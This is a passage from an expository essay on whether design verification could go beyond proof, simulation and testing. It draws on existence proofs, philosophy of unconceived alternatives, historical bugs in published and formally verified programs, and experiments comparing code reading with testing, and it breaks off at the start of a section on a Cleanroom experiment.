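If every coloring had at least one such group, the average would be at least 1. So some coloring has none. Averages add up whether or not the events are independent, so the overlap between groups does not affect the argument.

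With only 32 points, an example is easy to find without Erdős's argument. If the points are divided into six teams of five or six, with links colored red within a team and blue between teams, no one-colored group has more than six points. The argument is much more useful for larger groups. To avoid one-colored groups of 40, the team method works for up to 39 × 39 = 1,521 points, but Erdős's argument shows that a suitable coloring exists for 2^20, or 1,048,576. For decades, mathematicians could not find an explicit rule that came close to his result for large groups.

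His argument also lets us be confident about individual colorings. If somebody colors the links among those million points by fair coin tosses, the chance of a one-colored group of 40 is below 10^(−41). We can be practically certain that there isn't one without checking all of the roughly 10^193 groups. We know this about a coloring nobody has inspected because of a proof about how it was made, and that proof doesn't apply if the coin is biased.

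Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a similar argument in 1948. Suppose a noisy line flips each bit with probability 0.11. If we send every bit three times and take the majority, the message takes three times as long to send, and about 3.4% of its bits still come out wrong. More repetition reduces the errors but slows the message further. Shannon proved that codes exist that make errors on this line as rare as we like while sending almost one message bit for every two transmitted bits, and that no code can do this at a higher rate.

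Shannon assigned a random string of bits to each possible message. If the strings are long, the received string differs from the one sent in about 11% of places and from any unrelated string in about half, so the receiver can choose the nearest match. He showed that the average error over all such codes approaches zero as the strings get longer, and at least one code must be as good as the average.

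A receiver who used this method with 1,000-bit strings that each carry 400 bits of message would have to compare each received string with 2^400 possible strings. Shannon had proved that good codes exist, but not that anyone could use them. Practical codes came close to his limit only in 1993, when Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager had described another family of codes that can also come close, but they needed too much computing for the time, and most researchers forgot them until the 1990s.

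The same averaging argument works for a problem in verification. Suppose the specification is a formula with many variables, built from additions and multiplications, and somebody offers a 1,000-bit formula that is supposed to be equivalent. If each variable can take enough different values, any formula that is not equivalent gives a different answer on at least half of the inputs. A random list of 1,001 inputs therefore misses a given wrong formula with probability at most 1/2^1001. There are 2^1000 possible formulas, so the average number of wrong ones that the list misses is at most 1/2. Some list of 1,001 inputs must therefore catch every wrong formula, however many possible inputs there are.

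This proof is the right kind of support for a claim that better verification methods exist, although the method here is a set of tests. A similar proof for rhollerith's techniques would first need a precise description of them, and "neither proof nor simulation" only rules out two kinds of method.

The existence of a correct method can also be trivial. For any precise yes-or-no question about a design, some program gives the right answer, because one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". This doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which program is right.

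### Examples that already exist

Long before anyone built an airplane, birds were very strong evidence that an object heavier than air can fly, because whatever exists is possible. They did not show that people could build a flying machine with the engines they had, or that its wings should flap. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Birds were also poor evidence that an airliner of several hundred tonnes could fly, because the heaviest flying birds weigh less than about 20 kg.

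Nature has no equally clear example of verification without proof, simulation or testing. An experienced builder may see at a glance that a beam is too thin, but probably learned this from earlier beams that held or broke. A spider builds a working web without any apparent reasoning, but evolution produced its instincts, as it produced birds, through a very long series of trials. Spiders with worse webs tended to leave fewer descendants.

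Heuristic arguments, which can rest on an unproved assumption of independence, are a modest human-made example of reasoning that supports a conclusion without proving it. But because their error has no guaranteed limit, they are only weak evidence that a method could replace testing a new engine, much as a 20 kg bird that flies is only weak evidence that an airliner could.

### The record of unforeseen ideas

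Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence well, and that later scientists have found radically different ones that fit the same evidence equally well (quoted in Muntean 2022, *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*). He inferred that today's theories probably also have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of. His main cases are three 19th-century theories of heredity, by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. None of the three men thought of the kind of account that biologists later accepted.

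Muntean collects several objections, one of which is that three theories from one period of biology are a small and perhaps atypical sample. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, and Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that today's larger and better-connected scientific communities explore more alternatives. Stanford replied that modern science is better at testing ideas but worse at coming up with fundamentally new ones, because its institutions reward caution. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Stanford gives no evidence that current theories are likely to have plausible rivals nobody has thought of.

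Rowbottom extends the problem from theories to methods, instruments and experiments, which brings it closer to rhollerith's claim. In a *blind* trial, the participants do not know who is getting the real treatment, so their expectations can't affect the comparison. People could have run such trials for centuries before the first recorded one. It took place in the late 18th century, after Louis XVI appointed commissioners to investigate "animal magnetism", a supposed healing force. Similarly, Cavendish's experiment with a sensitive balance came long after Newton's death.

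These cases show that a useful method can go unnoticed even when nothing prevents people from using it. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) distinguishes alternatives that nobody happens to have thought of from those that current knowledge and methods prevent people from conceiving. In 1700, blind trials belonged to the first group and abstract interpretation to the second, since there were no computer programs to analyze. Today's unknown verification methods may include both kinds.

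But blind trials and Cavendish's balance are both ways of testing, and abstract interpretation gives proofs. The record is therefore much better evidence that people will find new tests and proofs than that they will find something else. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian lists 20 unforeseen verification methods and judges that only one of them, heuristic argument, was neither proof, simulation nor test. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 9%, that the next unforeseen method will also be none of the three. On the same assumptions, the chance that this will be true of at least one of the next ten is 1 − (20 × 21)/(30 × 31), or about 55%.

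So even a poor record can make it fairly likely that someone will eventually find another such method. But the figures depend heavily on how the historian counts, and they don't measure how good that method would be. The only such method on the list is weak.

Rowbottom asks why anyone should be confident that no unknown methods would change our verdicts, and points out that one can ask this without being confident that such methods exist. This supports rhollerith against somebody who rules out unknown methods, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a superintelligence probably has them.

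### What a failed search shows

The skeptic can also argue that if people have looked hard for a strong method other than proof, simulation or testing and have not found one, perhaps there isn't one. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) analyzes this kind of reasoning in science. Physicists, for example, have trusted some theories they could not yet test, partly because nobody had found a good alternative.

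Dawid and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if scientists have looked for an alternative to a theory and found none, this makes it more probable that the theory agrees with all past and future observations.

Their proof works through the unknown number of alternatives. Let *y*ₖ be the probability that there are exactly *k* of them, *t*ₖ the probability of *T* in that case, and *f*ₖ the probability that the search fails. For a problem of fixed difficulty,

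*P*(*T* and *F*) − *P*(*T*)*P*(*F*) = ½ Σ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ),

where the sum covers every pair of numbers *i* and *k*. More alternatives make it no easier to have found the right theory, and no harder to find another one. Each pair of brackets therefore contains two positive numbers, two negative ones, or a zero, so no term in the sum is negative. If at least one term is positive, *F* supports *T*. The formula assumes that *F* affects the credibility of *T* only through the number of alternatives. The full theorem also allows for uncertainty about how difficult the problem is, but assumes that the difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. Frederik Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version without this second assumption.

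Dawid and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness, which is that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard, and may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. This matters a great deal for rhollerith's claim, which is about methods too hard for people to find.

The first part of their reasoning carries over from theories to verification methods. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that no strong new kind of method exists, and a 25% chance each that one exists and is easy or hard for people to find. The search certainly fails if there is nothing to find. Say it fails 10% of the time if the method is easy to find, and 90% of the time if it is hard. Bayes' rule then gives:

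| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that the search fails | After it fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No such method exists | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| One exists and is easy to find | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| One exists and is hard to find | 25% | 90% | 30% |

The failed search makes it more likely that no such method exists, which gives some support to jacob_cannell's view. But it mostly rules out methods that people would have found easily. The chance that there is a method that is hard for people to find, which is what rhollerith had in mind, rises from 25% to 30%. A failed human search would provide no evidence about whether a method completely beyond human reach exists.

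The table also assumes that people have searched hard. Many engineers have looked for better ways to verify designs, but few seem to have looked specifically for a way that avoids proof, simulation and testing, because an engineer who can run a test has little reason to look for one.

Critics doubt that the no-alternatives argument can give a theory much support, even in physics. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, says that it begs the question against empiricists, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018), argues that the formal version fails to do what Dawid intended, because the support it provides is significant only for implausible starting probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument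 need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required starting probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

Dawid and colleagues suggest that if similar theories in the same research program have repeatedly passed later tests, this is evidence that good alternatives are rare there. In their example, particle physicists had strongly believed since the 1980s that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and experimenters discovered a Higgs particle in 2012. Nobody has a comparable series of successful predictions about which kinds of verification method exist.

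### Who has to prove what

The lack of a proof that a method is impossible does not show that it is possible, though people often reason as if it did. Van Inwagen compared this mistake to misreading a map that marks some islands "uninhabitable" but does not claim to mark all of them. An unmarked island on such a map may still be uninhabitable. The theorems of Turing and Rice show that some methods are impossible, but no such result covers most of the methods that rhollerith might have meant.

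It is also a mistake to conclude that an unknown method is impossible because nobody has reported finding it. The lack of reports is stronger evidence when many people have looked and when the method would be easy to find.

Neither side can therefore establish its view by pointing out that the other has no proof. rhollerith claimed that the methods *probably* exist, which requires evidence that puts the probability above one half. The existing example and the record of unforeseen ideas may be enough if even a weak method counts, but they fall well short if the method must be strong enough to replace testing for complicated designs. Anyone who puts the chance of a strong method near zero also needs evidence, and the theorems and the failed search do not provide enough.

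How much evidence to demand also depends on the decision it will inform. An engineer who proposes to skip the trial of a new engine because an adviser has an unexplained method should have to show that the method works, for example by comparing its past verdicts with what happened. If the adviser has been right about all of 300 independently chosen designs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate on designs of that kind is below about 1%. This would be a good reason to trust the method even if nobody understood it, though the evidence would come from tests of the earlier designs. But somebody whose safety depends on a rival having to run trials that others can see should not assume that the rival has no way to avoid them just because nobody can describe one.

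## Programs argued correct before they were run

Since the 1960s, programmers have published programs with arguments that they work, sometimes without having run them. Other people later checked some of these programs, and the results are a partial record of how reliable such arguments are.

Several computing pioneers hoped that arguing a program correct would largely replace running it to check. In 1969, Tony Hoare wrote that everything a program will do can in principle be deduced from its text. John McCarthy's *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), the text of a talk he had last given in 1962, compares debugging with trying to verify a theorem by substituting numbers, and calls it "a mathematical disgrace".

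### Naur's text formatter

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1969), in *Programming by action clusters*, proposed a systematic way to build a program. The programmer turns the requirements into short groups of statements and assembles the program from these. Naur illustrated this with about 25 lines of code in the language Algol 60, and argued informally that they were correct. The program takes a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters, and rearranges it by three rules:

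- It may break a line only where the text has a blank or a newline.
- It must fill each line as far as possible.
- No line may have more than MAXPOS characters.

The program collects each word in a buffer (a temporary store) before printing it. In outline, it repeats these steps:

1. Read a character.
2. If the character is part of a word, add it to the buffer. If the buffer already holds MAXPOS characters, raise an alarm and stop.
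3. If the character is a blank or a newline, the word is complete. If there is room on the line for a blank and the word, print a blank. Otherwise start a new line. Then print the word and empty the buffer.

Suppose MAXPOS is 7 and the text is "the cat sat". The program should print "the cat" on one line and "sat" on the next. When it reaches the first blank, it has "the" in the buffer and room on the line, so it prints a blank and then "the". The line now has four characters. Another blank and "cat" would make eight, so the program puts "cat" on a new line. It then reads "sat" but never prints it, because the text ends without another blank. It also tries to read past the end of the text, because only an overlong word makes it stop.

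Burt Leavenworth, who reviewed the paper in 1970, noticed the blank in front of the first word. In 1971 Ralph London found that the program doesn't stop, and published a corrected version with a more rigorous proof. He proved, among other things, that the program correctly separates the words it prints. But he did not prove that it prints all of them, and his version still lost the last word. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, pointed this out along with other faults. Stephen Schach's software engineering textbooks give this count:

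| Reader | New faults | Running total | One of the faults |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Leavenworth, 1970 | 1 | 1 | Unwanted blank before the first word |
| London, 1971 | 3 | 4 | Stops only if a word is too long |
| Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975 | 3 | 7 | Last word lost unless a blank or newline follows |

The total number of errors is more certain than how many to credit to each person. Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, credits London with correcting only one error.

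The short run on "the cat sat" reveals all three faults in the table, so Naur would have learned more from one ordinary test than readers learned from two published arguments. But the readers also found faults by reading, as wnoise did with the ten-dollar program.

Some of the trouble came from the specification. Naur's rules don't cover what to do with two blanks in a row or how the text ends. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer, more careful version, but in 1985 Bertrand Meyer found fault with that too. *On formalism in specifications* (Colyer, 2016) summarizes his complaints. One is that the new version requires the output to match the input up to the point of an error but doesn't define that point, which could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word. Meyer wrote a specification in mathematical notation, then used what he had learned to write a better one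 in English.

Goodenough and Gerhart proved that tests can sometimes show that a program has no errors. A rule for choosing sets of tests is *reliable* if the program either passes every set that follows the rule or fails every one. The rule is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one such set exposes it. If a rule is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one set passes them all, and it has no errors, because an error would have made at least one set fail. Showing that a rule is reliable is difficult and usually requires reasoning about the program. Anyone who wants tests to establish more than the cases tried therefore needs an argument as well.

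### A dozen published programs

Gerhart's 1976 report includes a paper she wrote with Lawrence Yelowitz on faults and unclear points in published programs. The paper lists twelve cases, many from papers and textbooks that taught better ways to program.

In some of these cases, the specification was too weak. One program was supposed to set *J* to 0 if a number was prime and to 1 if it was not. Its formal specification restricted the result only when *J* was 0 or 1, so a program that always set *J* to 2 would have satisfied it. Several authors specified sorting as putting a list in order, without requiring the result to contain the original items, so replacing every item with 0 would meet the specification.

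Gerhart had made the same kind of mistake. In her doctoral thesis, she proved that a program generates magic squares, which contain each whole number from 1 to *n*² once and have equal sums along every row, column and main diagonal. But her specification required only the equal sums, which a square of zeros also has. She and Yelowitz had heard of a professor who set this incomplete specification as an exercise and received the square of zeros from a student. They recommend looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies a specification before proving anything about a serious program.

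In other cases the programmer had overlooked how the computer would carry out the program. A textbook gave a program in PL/I, an IBM language, to search a table of *N* entries. The loop continued while the position *I* was at most *N* and entry *I* was not the one wanted. If the item was missing, *I* reached *N* + 1 and the first condition failed, which should have ended the loop. But all but one of the PL/I compilers also evaluated the second condition, so the program tried to look up entry *N* + 1, which didn't exist, and stopped with an error.

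Another program was meant to find primes by crossing out multiples. It stored the number 2 at position 0, but used the position instead of the number as its step size, so it would have moved forward zero places at a time and never finished. Gerhart and Yelowitz found the error on the first pass of a simulation by hand.

An argument can also be faulty when the program is right. One program repeatedly multiplied by a matrix (a table of numbers) until the largest entry reached a target. The argument for its correctness relied on a variable being the largest entry in the current matrix, but the variable held the largest entry so far. In one example, the largest entry falls from 0.95 to 0.925 after a multiplication, while the variable stays at 0.95. The program still stops at the right time, because it would already have stopped if an earlier matrix had reached the target.

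Gerhart and Yelowitz concluded that most of the programs were well designed and that the errors were not deep. Testing or simulation by hand would easily have found the errors in three of the four programs that came with proofs. They recommended both mathematical reasoning and testing, because each can find errors that the other misses.

These cases do not show how often such arguments fail. Gerhart and Yelowitz came across the errors in their normal reading and did not count the sound programs they read. The twelve cases would be 60% of the programs if they had read 20, but only 1.2% if they had read 1,000. People retell the story of Naur's program because so much was wrong with it, and a short proof that turns out to be right is less interesting to retell. But most code gets fewer critical readers than a textbook example, so many of its errors probably never reach the literature. The famous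 failures show that competent people can be sure of a program, publish an argument for it and be wrong. They are much weaker evidence about a reasoner that makes far fewer slips.

### An operating system built in layers

The best-known success from this period is THE, an operating system that let one computer work on several programs at once. Edsger Dijkstra and a small team built it at the Technische Hogeschool Eindhoven, whose initials it takes as its name, and Dijkstra described it in 1968.

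Concurrent systems are very hard to test. Two processes (running programs) of 20 steps each can interleave in 137,846,528,820 ways, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. Programmers often can't reproduce the fault, because the timing changes from run to run. According to Gerhart's report, it is impossible to verify this kind of program by testing.

Dijkstra designed the system so that these timings would not matter. Processes coordinated through *semaphores*, shared counters that can make a process wait until another has finished something. This let him argue that the processes worked together correctly whatever their relative speeds.

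He also divided the system into layers. The lowest shared the processor among the processes. Higher layers moved data between main memory and a magnetic drum, handled messages to the operator, and managed input and output. Each layer relied only on the ones below, so the team could argue that one layer was correct and test it before adding the next. If each of five layers has 20 relevant situations, testing the layers one at a time takes 100 tests, while testing every combination would take 20^5, or 3.2 million.

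Dijkstra reported that testing revealed only trivial coding errors, about one for every 500 instructions, and that the team found each within ten minutes. Before testing was complete, he promised that the finished system would be flawless.

Dijkstra's THE operating system is good evidence that a designer can settle hard questions by argument, including ones that tests could hardly answer. The design was sound, but programmers still had to code it accurately. At one error per 500 instructions, a program of 10,000 instructions would have about 20 errors when first run, and a single error can stop an operating system. In IBM's later Cleanroom method, programmers argued that their code was correct and a separate team ran it.

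The evidence for THE comes from Dijkstra, its designer, and the system was small by later standards. In notes on how to write programs, he warned that the difference in scale between a demonstration program and a large one is a major source of difficulty.

### Half of a sum

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating this with what remains. Jon Bentley used it in a 1983 magazine column to teach programmers how to reason about their code, and he later included it in his book *Programming Pearls* with an argument for its correctness. Meyer bases a quiz on the same problem in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* because few practitioners have learned these ideas, even almost forty years after the column.

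In 2006 Joshua Bloch revealed that Bentley's program had a bug. So did Bloch's own version in the standard library of the Java language, where nobody had noticed it for about nine years. Both calculated the middle position as

(low + high)/2,

where "low" and "high" are the ends of the part still to be searched.

Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000. Their sum, 2,700,000,000, exceeds this limit, so the computer in effect subtracts 2^32 and gets −1,594,967,296. Half of this is −797,483,648, whereas the correct middle is 1,350,000,000. The program then fails when it tries to look up an item at the negative position.

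The solution is to calculate low + (high − low)/2. Here the difference is 300,000,000, half of it is 150,000,000, and adding low gives 1,350,000,000. No intermediate result is larger than high.

Bentley's argument was sound except for the assumption that "+" in the program adds whole numbers without limit. He had also tested the program, but the fault appears only in lists of more than about a billion items, which were too large for most computers in 1983. Bloch learned of the fault because it broke somebody's program. A formal proof based on an accurate description of 32-bit arithmetic could have revealed it much earlier, and logical rules for numbers that wrap around in this way had existed since 1969.

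### Many readers or one strict machine

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in a 1979 paper that program proofs would never give much confidence. They said mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result. Hardly anyone will do this for a proof about a large program, they argued, because such proofs are long and tedious. The three also worried that builders who trust a proof will leave out safety margins. The designers of the language Euclid, for example, had made no special provision for handling unexpected errors because they expected every program written in it to be verified.

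Several readers replied in November 1979. Leonard Zettel, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), defended trying to write programs that are themselves elegant proofs of their specifications, and said that reading well-written programs had greatly improved his understanding. Leslie Lamport objected that a vote does not decide whether a theorem is correct.

A proof by Lamport later became a good test of the issue. In 1985 he and Michael Melliar-Smith published a method for keeping computers' clocks in step as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty. Each computer reads all the clocks, replaces any reading that differs too much from its own with its own reading, and sets its clock to the average. For example, if a computer reads the other clocks as 3, 6 and 5,000 milliseconds ahead and its limit is 10, it moves its clock forward by (0 + 3 + 6 + 0)/4 = 2.25 milliseconds.

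John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke tried to reproduce the proof with a program that checks formal proofs. In 1989 they reported that the proof, though unusually precise and detailed, had several flaws that, as far as they knew, no reader had noticed. The method still worked, but with slightly different assumptions and limits on its settings.

This counts against De Millo and colleagues, since a machine succeeded where the community of readers had failed. It also counts against relying on a careful expert's informal argument. Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker can be a small program that people have verified. A reader who trusts the checker doesn't have to read the proof, but still has to read the statement being proved.

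### Bugs in verified software

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler, and its developers proved that its translation preserves the program's behavior. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the early successes of large-scale software verification. Verifying it took a lot of work, however. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

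In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah provided strong independent evidence for the value of CompCert's proofs. They wrote a tool that generates random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried crashed or produced wrong code at some point. In CompCert, they found wrong translations only in early versions, and these came from parts the proofs did not cover. After about six years of computing time, they had found none in the version then under development.

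They also found a problem in how CompCert's proof modelled the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field that holds only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Its developers had left this limit out of their formal description of the processor. As with binary search, the reasoning was valid for a machine that could handle a wider range of numbers than the real one, though this time another program caught the error.

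In a 2017 paper, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported finding 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and cooperate over a network. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, files and network. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate.

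| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---:|
| Code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of these bugs could crash a server or return wrong results, so the owners of such a system could not have safely skipped testing. But they could have concentrated their tests on the parts the proof did not cover. This would have saved them much work, because protocol errors often depend on rare coincidences of timing that tests tend to miss.

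### The gap between a proof and the world

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this gap can never close completely. A proof can establish facts conclusively about a program as an abstract object, but a program can also be something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Only observation can show whether a particular chip will follow the rules in the proof. Hoare's claim that deduction can reveal everything a program will do is therefore true of ideal machines at most.

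His article angered many people in the field. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), including Gerhart, protested in a letter to the same journal. They cited work such as Avra Cohn's proofs about the design of the Viper microprocessor. Such proofs reduce the gap, because an engineer who has verified the program, the compiler and the processor's design no longer has to assume that they are correct. But Cohn stressed that such a proof connects one description with another, and that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip in the same sense.

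Fetzer's point is correct but matters less than it may seem. Every program on a computer depends on the same chip, and its owners have watched it carry out an enormous number of instructions. That is a very good reason, though not a proof, to expect the next program to run according to the rules. Someone who verifies a new program by reasoning alone is therefore relying on other people's tests of the hardware.

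Brian Cantwell Smith, in his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness*, was more concerned with how well a specification fits the world. People write a specification by making a simplified model of the world and stating what should happen in it. A proof can show that the program matches the specification, but not that the model is good enough. Smith's example is an American radar system in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had forgotten to consider.

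A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification left out the moon. A test on data invented by the same designers would have left it out too. But if they had left the radar on for a month, the moon would have appeared without anyone having to think of it. A superintelligence might well have remembered the moon, but it would still need a way to know that it had not forgotten anything else.

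In practice, most software became reliable by other means. Hoare (1996) surveyed large projects and found that they relied on inspections, many kinds of tests, the gradual removal of errors from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Formal methods and proofs played only a small direct part, though he thought they were useful for understanding programs.

### Proofs written by AI

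AI is reducing the work that formal proof takes, which has been its greatest practical obstacle. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project. Researchers working with Dafny, a language designed for verification, built a tool that uses a language model to suggest the annotations Dafny's automatic prover needs. The prover rejects wrong suggestions, so the model's mistakes don't make the proof unreliable.

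Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, but Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification cheap enough to use on far more software. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

The progress so far supports rhollerith's view that people test so much partly because proofs are too hard for them. But these are ordinary proofs, and each establishes only the exact claim proved. For example, if an AI proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, the program could still calculate the wrong answer.

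As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. A proof checker would accept a correct proof that Gerhart's square of zeros satisfies her original requirements, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. If the same AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, someone still has to check that the specification describes what the user wants. Searching for an absurd program that satisfies the specification is a good way to start, and an AI can help with that too.

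## Experiments comparing human reading with testing

Famous failures like Naur's text formatter show that careful readers can miss faults, but not how often they do. To measure this, researchers have taken programs with known faults, asked some people to find the faults by reading the code and others by running it, and counted how many each group found.

### Two early experiments

William Hetzel ran one of the first such experiments for his 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of North Carolina, with 39 people and three PL/I programs. People who read the code found about 37% of the faults, while those who tested the programs against their specifications found about 48% and those who combined tests with some reading found about 47%.

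*A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (Myers, 1978) describes an experiment in which 59 very experienced professionals looked for errors in a PL/I version of Naur's program. The program had about 60 statements and 15 known errors. Sixteen people tested it with only the specification and found an average of 4.5 errors. Another 16 tested it with both the specification and the code and found an average of 5.4. The other 27 read through the code in teams of three, and the teams found an average of 5.7 errors each.

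These differences are too small to show that one method finds more errors than another. Reading took more working time per error because it occupied three people. Even the teams missed more than 60% of the errors in a very short program. The best results came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. If two people each find half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 75%.

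### Professionals who did better by reading

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, studied 42 students and 32 professional programmers, who came from NASA and one of its contractors and had an average of ten years' experience. They used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, including a version of Naur's, with 34 faults in total. The programs' original authors had made most of these faults, and the researchers added others. Each person examined three programs, using a different method for each:

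- *Reading.* The reader got the specification and the code but could not run it. He or she worked out what each small piece did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- *Functional testing.* The tester got the specification and a working program, but not the code, and chose inputs to cover each kind of case and the boundaries between them.
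- *Structural testing.* The tester got the code and a working program, and chose inputs that would together execute every statement. Only then did he or she see the specification and check the outputs against it.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults per hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The code had no comments, so reading was harder than it would often be in practice. Among the students, reading had no clear advantage over functional testing. Across all 74 people, reading and functional testing each found just over half of the faults, and structural testing found 41%.

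The methods were good at finding different kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong starting value | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Wrong calculation | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Wrong path through the program | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Wrong assumption about another part | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Misuse of a data structure | 21% | 28% | 27% |

One fault of the fourth kind was in the text formatter, which used the letter "z" to mark its input store as empty and so ignored any line that began with "z". A tester would see this fault only after typing such a line, whereas a reader could see it in the code. Structural testers were especially bad at finding omitted code. They found only 39% of these faults, which makes sense, because executing every statement does not reveal a missing one.

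The testers' inputs exposed about 68% of the faults by making the program give a wrong result, but the testers noticed only about 70% of the exposed faults. Testing therefore depended on human attention too, though having a computer compare outputs with known correct answers would remove much of this weakness.

### Students who did better by testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight similar experiments with a total of 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. The experiments used three C programs of 146 to 209 lines, each in two versions with seven faults. Some tests were based on the specification. Others were based on the code and aimed to make every decision in the program go each way at least once. Students found about 79% of the faults with the specification-based tests and 78% with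 the code-based tests. They found only 47% by reading the code, which they tried in six of the eight experiments, and reading did worse than testing in all six.

The scoring favored testing, however. Testers got credit for writing a test that could expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. If these testers would also have noticed only 70% of the faults they exposed, counting only those would lower their score to about 55%, much closer to the readers'.

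Readers tended to miss misspelled messages, incorrect starting values and missing conditions more than other faults. They did much better on one program than on the other two, and the researchers could not explain why. Faults of the same kind could be easy to find in one program and hard to find in another, so knowing the kind of fault is not much help in predicting whether a reader will miss it.

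| Experiment | Reading | Testing from the specification | Testing that also used the code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hetzel | 37% | 48% | 47% |
| Myers | 38% | 30% | 36% |
| Basili and Selby | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Juristo and colleagues | 47% | 79% | 78% |

The four experiments gave conflicting results about which method is better, and they differ in too many ways to compare their percentages directly. For example, the readers in Myers's experiment worked in teams, while most readers in the other experiments worked alone. But in all four, people who read a short program missed about half or more of its faults.

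### Programming without running the program

In the early 1980s, Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM developed Cleanroom, a method that relied much more heavily on reading. The name comes from the rooms where chip makers keep dust out instead of cleaning it off afterwards, as Oruganti (1992) explains in *Experimental Evaluation of the Cleanroom Software Development Method*. Programmers may not run their own code. They write a precise specification, break it into smaller and smaller parts, and write next to each part what it should do. A team then meets to check every part by argument, and every member must agree that it is correct.

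A separate group runs the program only after this. These testers choose inputs at random, in proportion to how often they expect users to enter them. If they expect 46% of commands to be queries and 8% to be print requests, they generate commands at those rates. They do this to estimate how long the program will run before it fails, but they also send any errors back to the programmers for correction. Linger (1993), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, reports that fewer than 3% of the errors in large systems cause nearly two-thirds of the failures, and such random tests tend to find those errors first.

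Linger gives a small loop that shows what the team has to check. It starts with a whole number *x* that is at least 0:

```
while x > 1 do
    x := x - 2
```

The loop is supposed to turn every odd number into 1 and every even number into 0. The team asks three questions:

1. *Does the loop always stop?* Yes. Each pass makes *x* smaller by 2, so *x* cannot stay above 1 forever.
2. *If x is above 1, does one pass followed by the intended result give the right answer?* Yes. Subtracting 2 from such a number leaves a number that is at least 0, and it is odd exactly when *x* was odd. The intended result for *x* − 2 is therefore the same as for *x*.
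3. *If x is not above 1, is it right to do nothing?* Yes. In that case *x* is 0 or 1, which is already the answer.

These answers cover every starting value. If the programmer had written "*x* > 0" by mistake, a test on 6 would still give 0, but the second question would have to cover *x* = 1, where subtracting 2 gives −1. A careful team would notice this, as would anyone who tested an odd number.

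Linger says that a team can answer most such questions in a few seconds, and that an error can go undetected only if every member gets the same question wrong. But people with the same training who discuss the same code in the same room often overlook the same things, so extra members help less than they would if their mistakes were independent.

### The Cleanroom experiment

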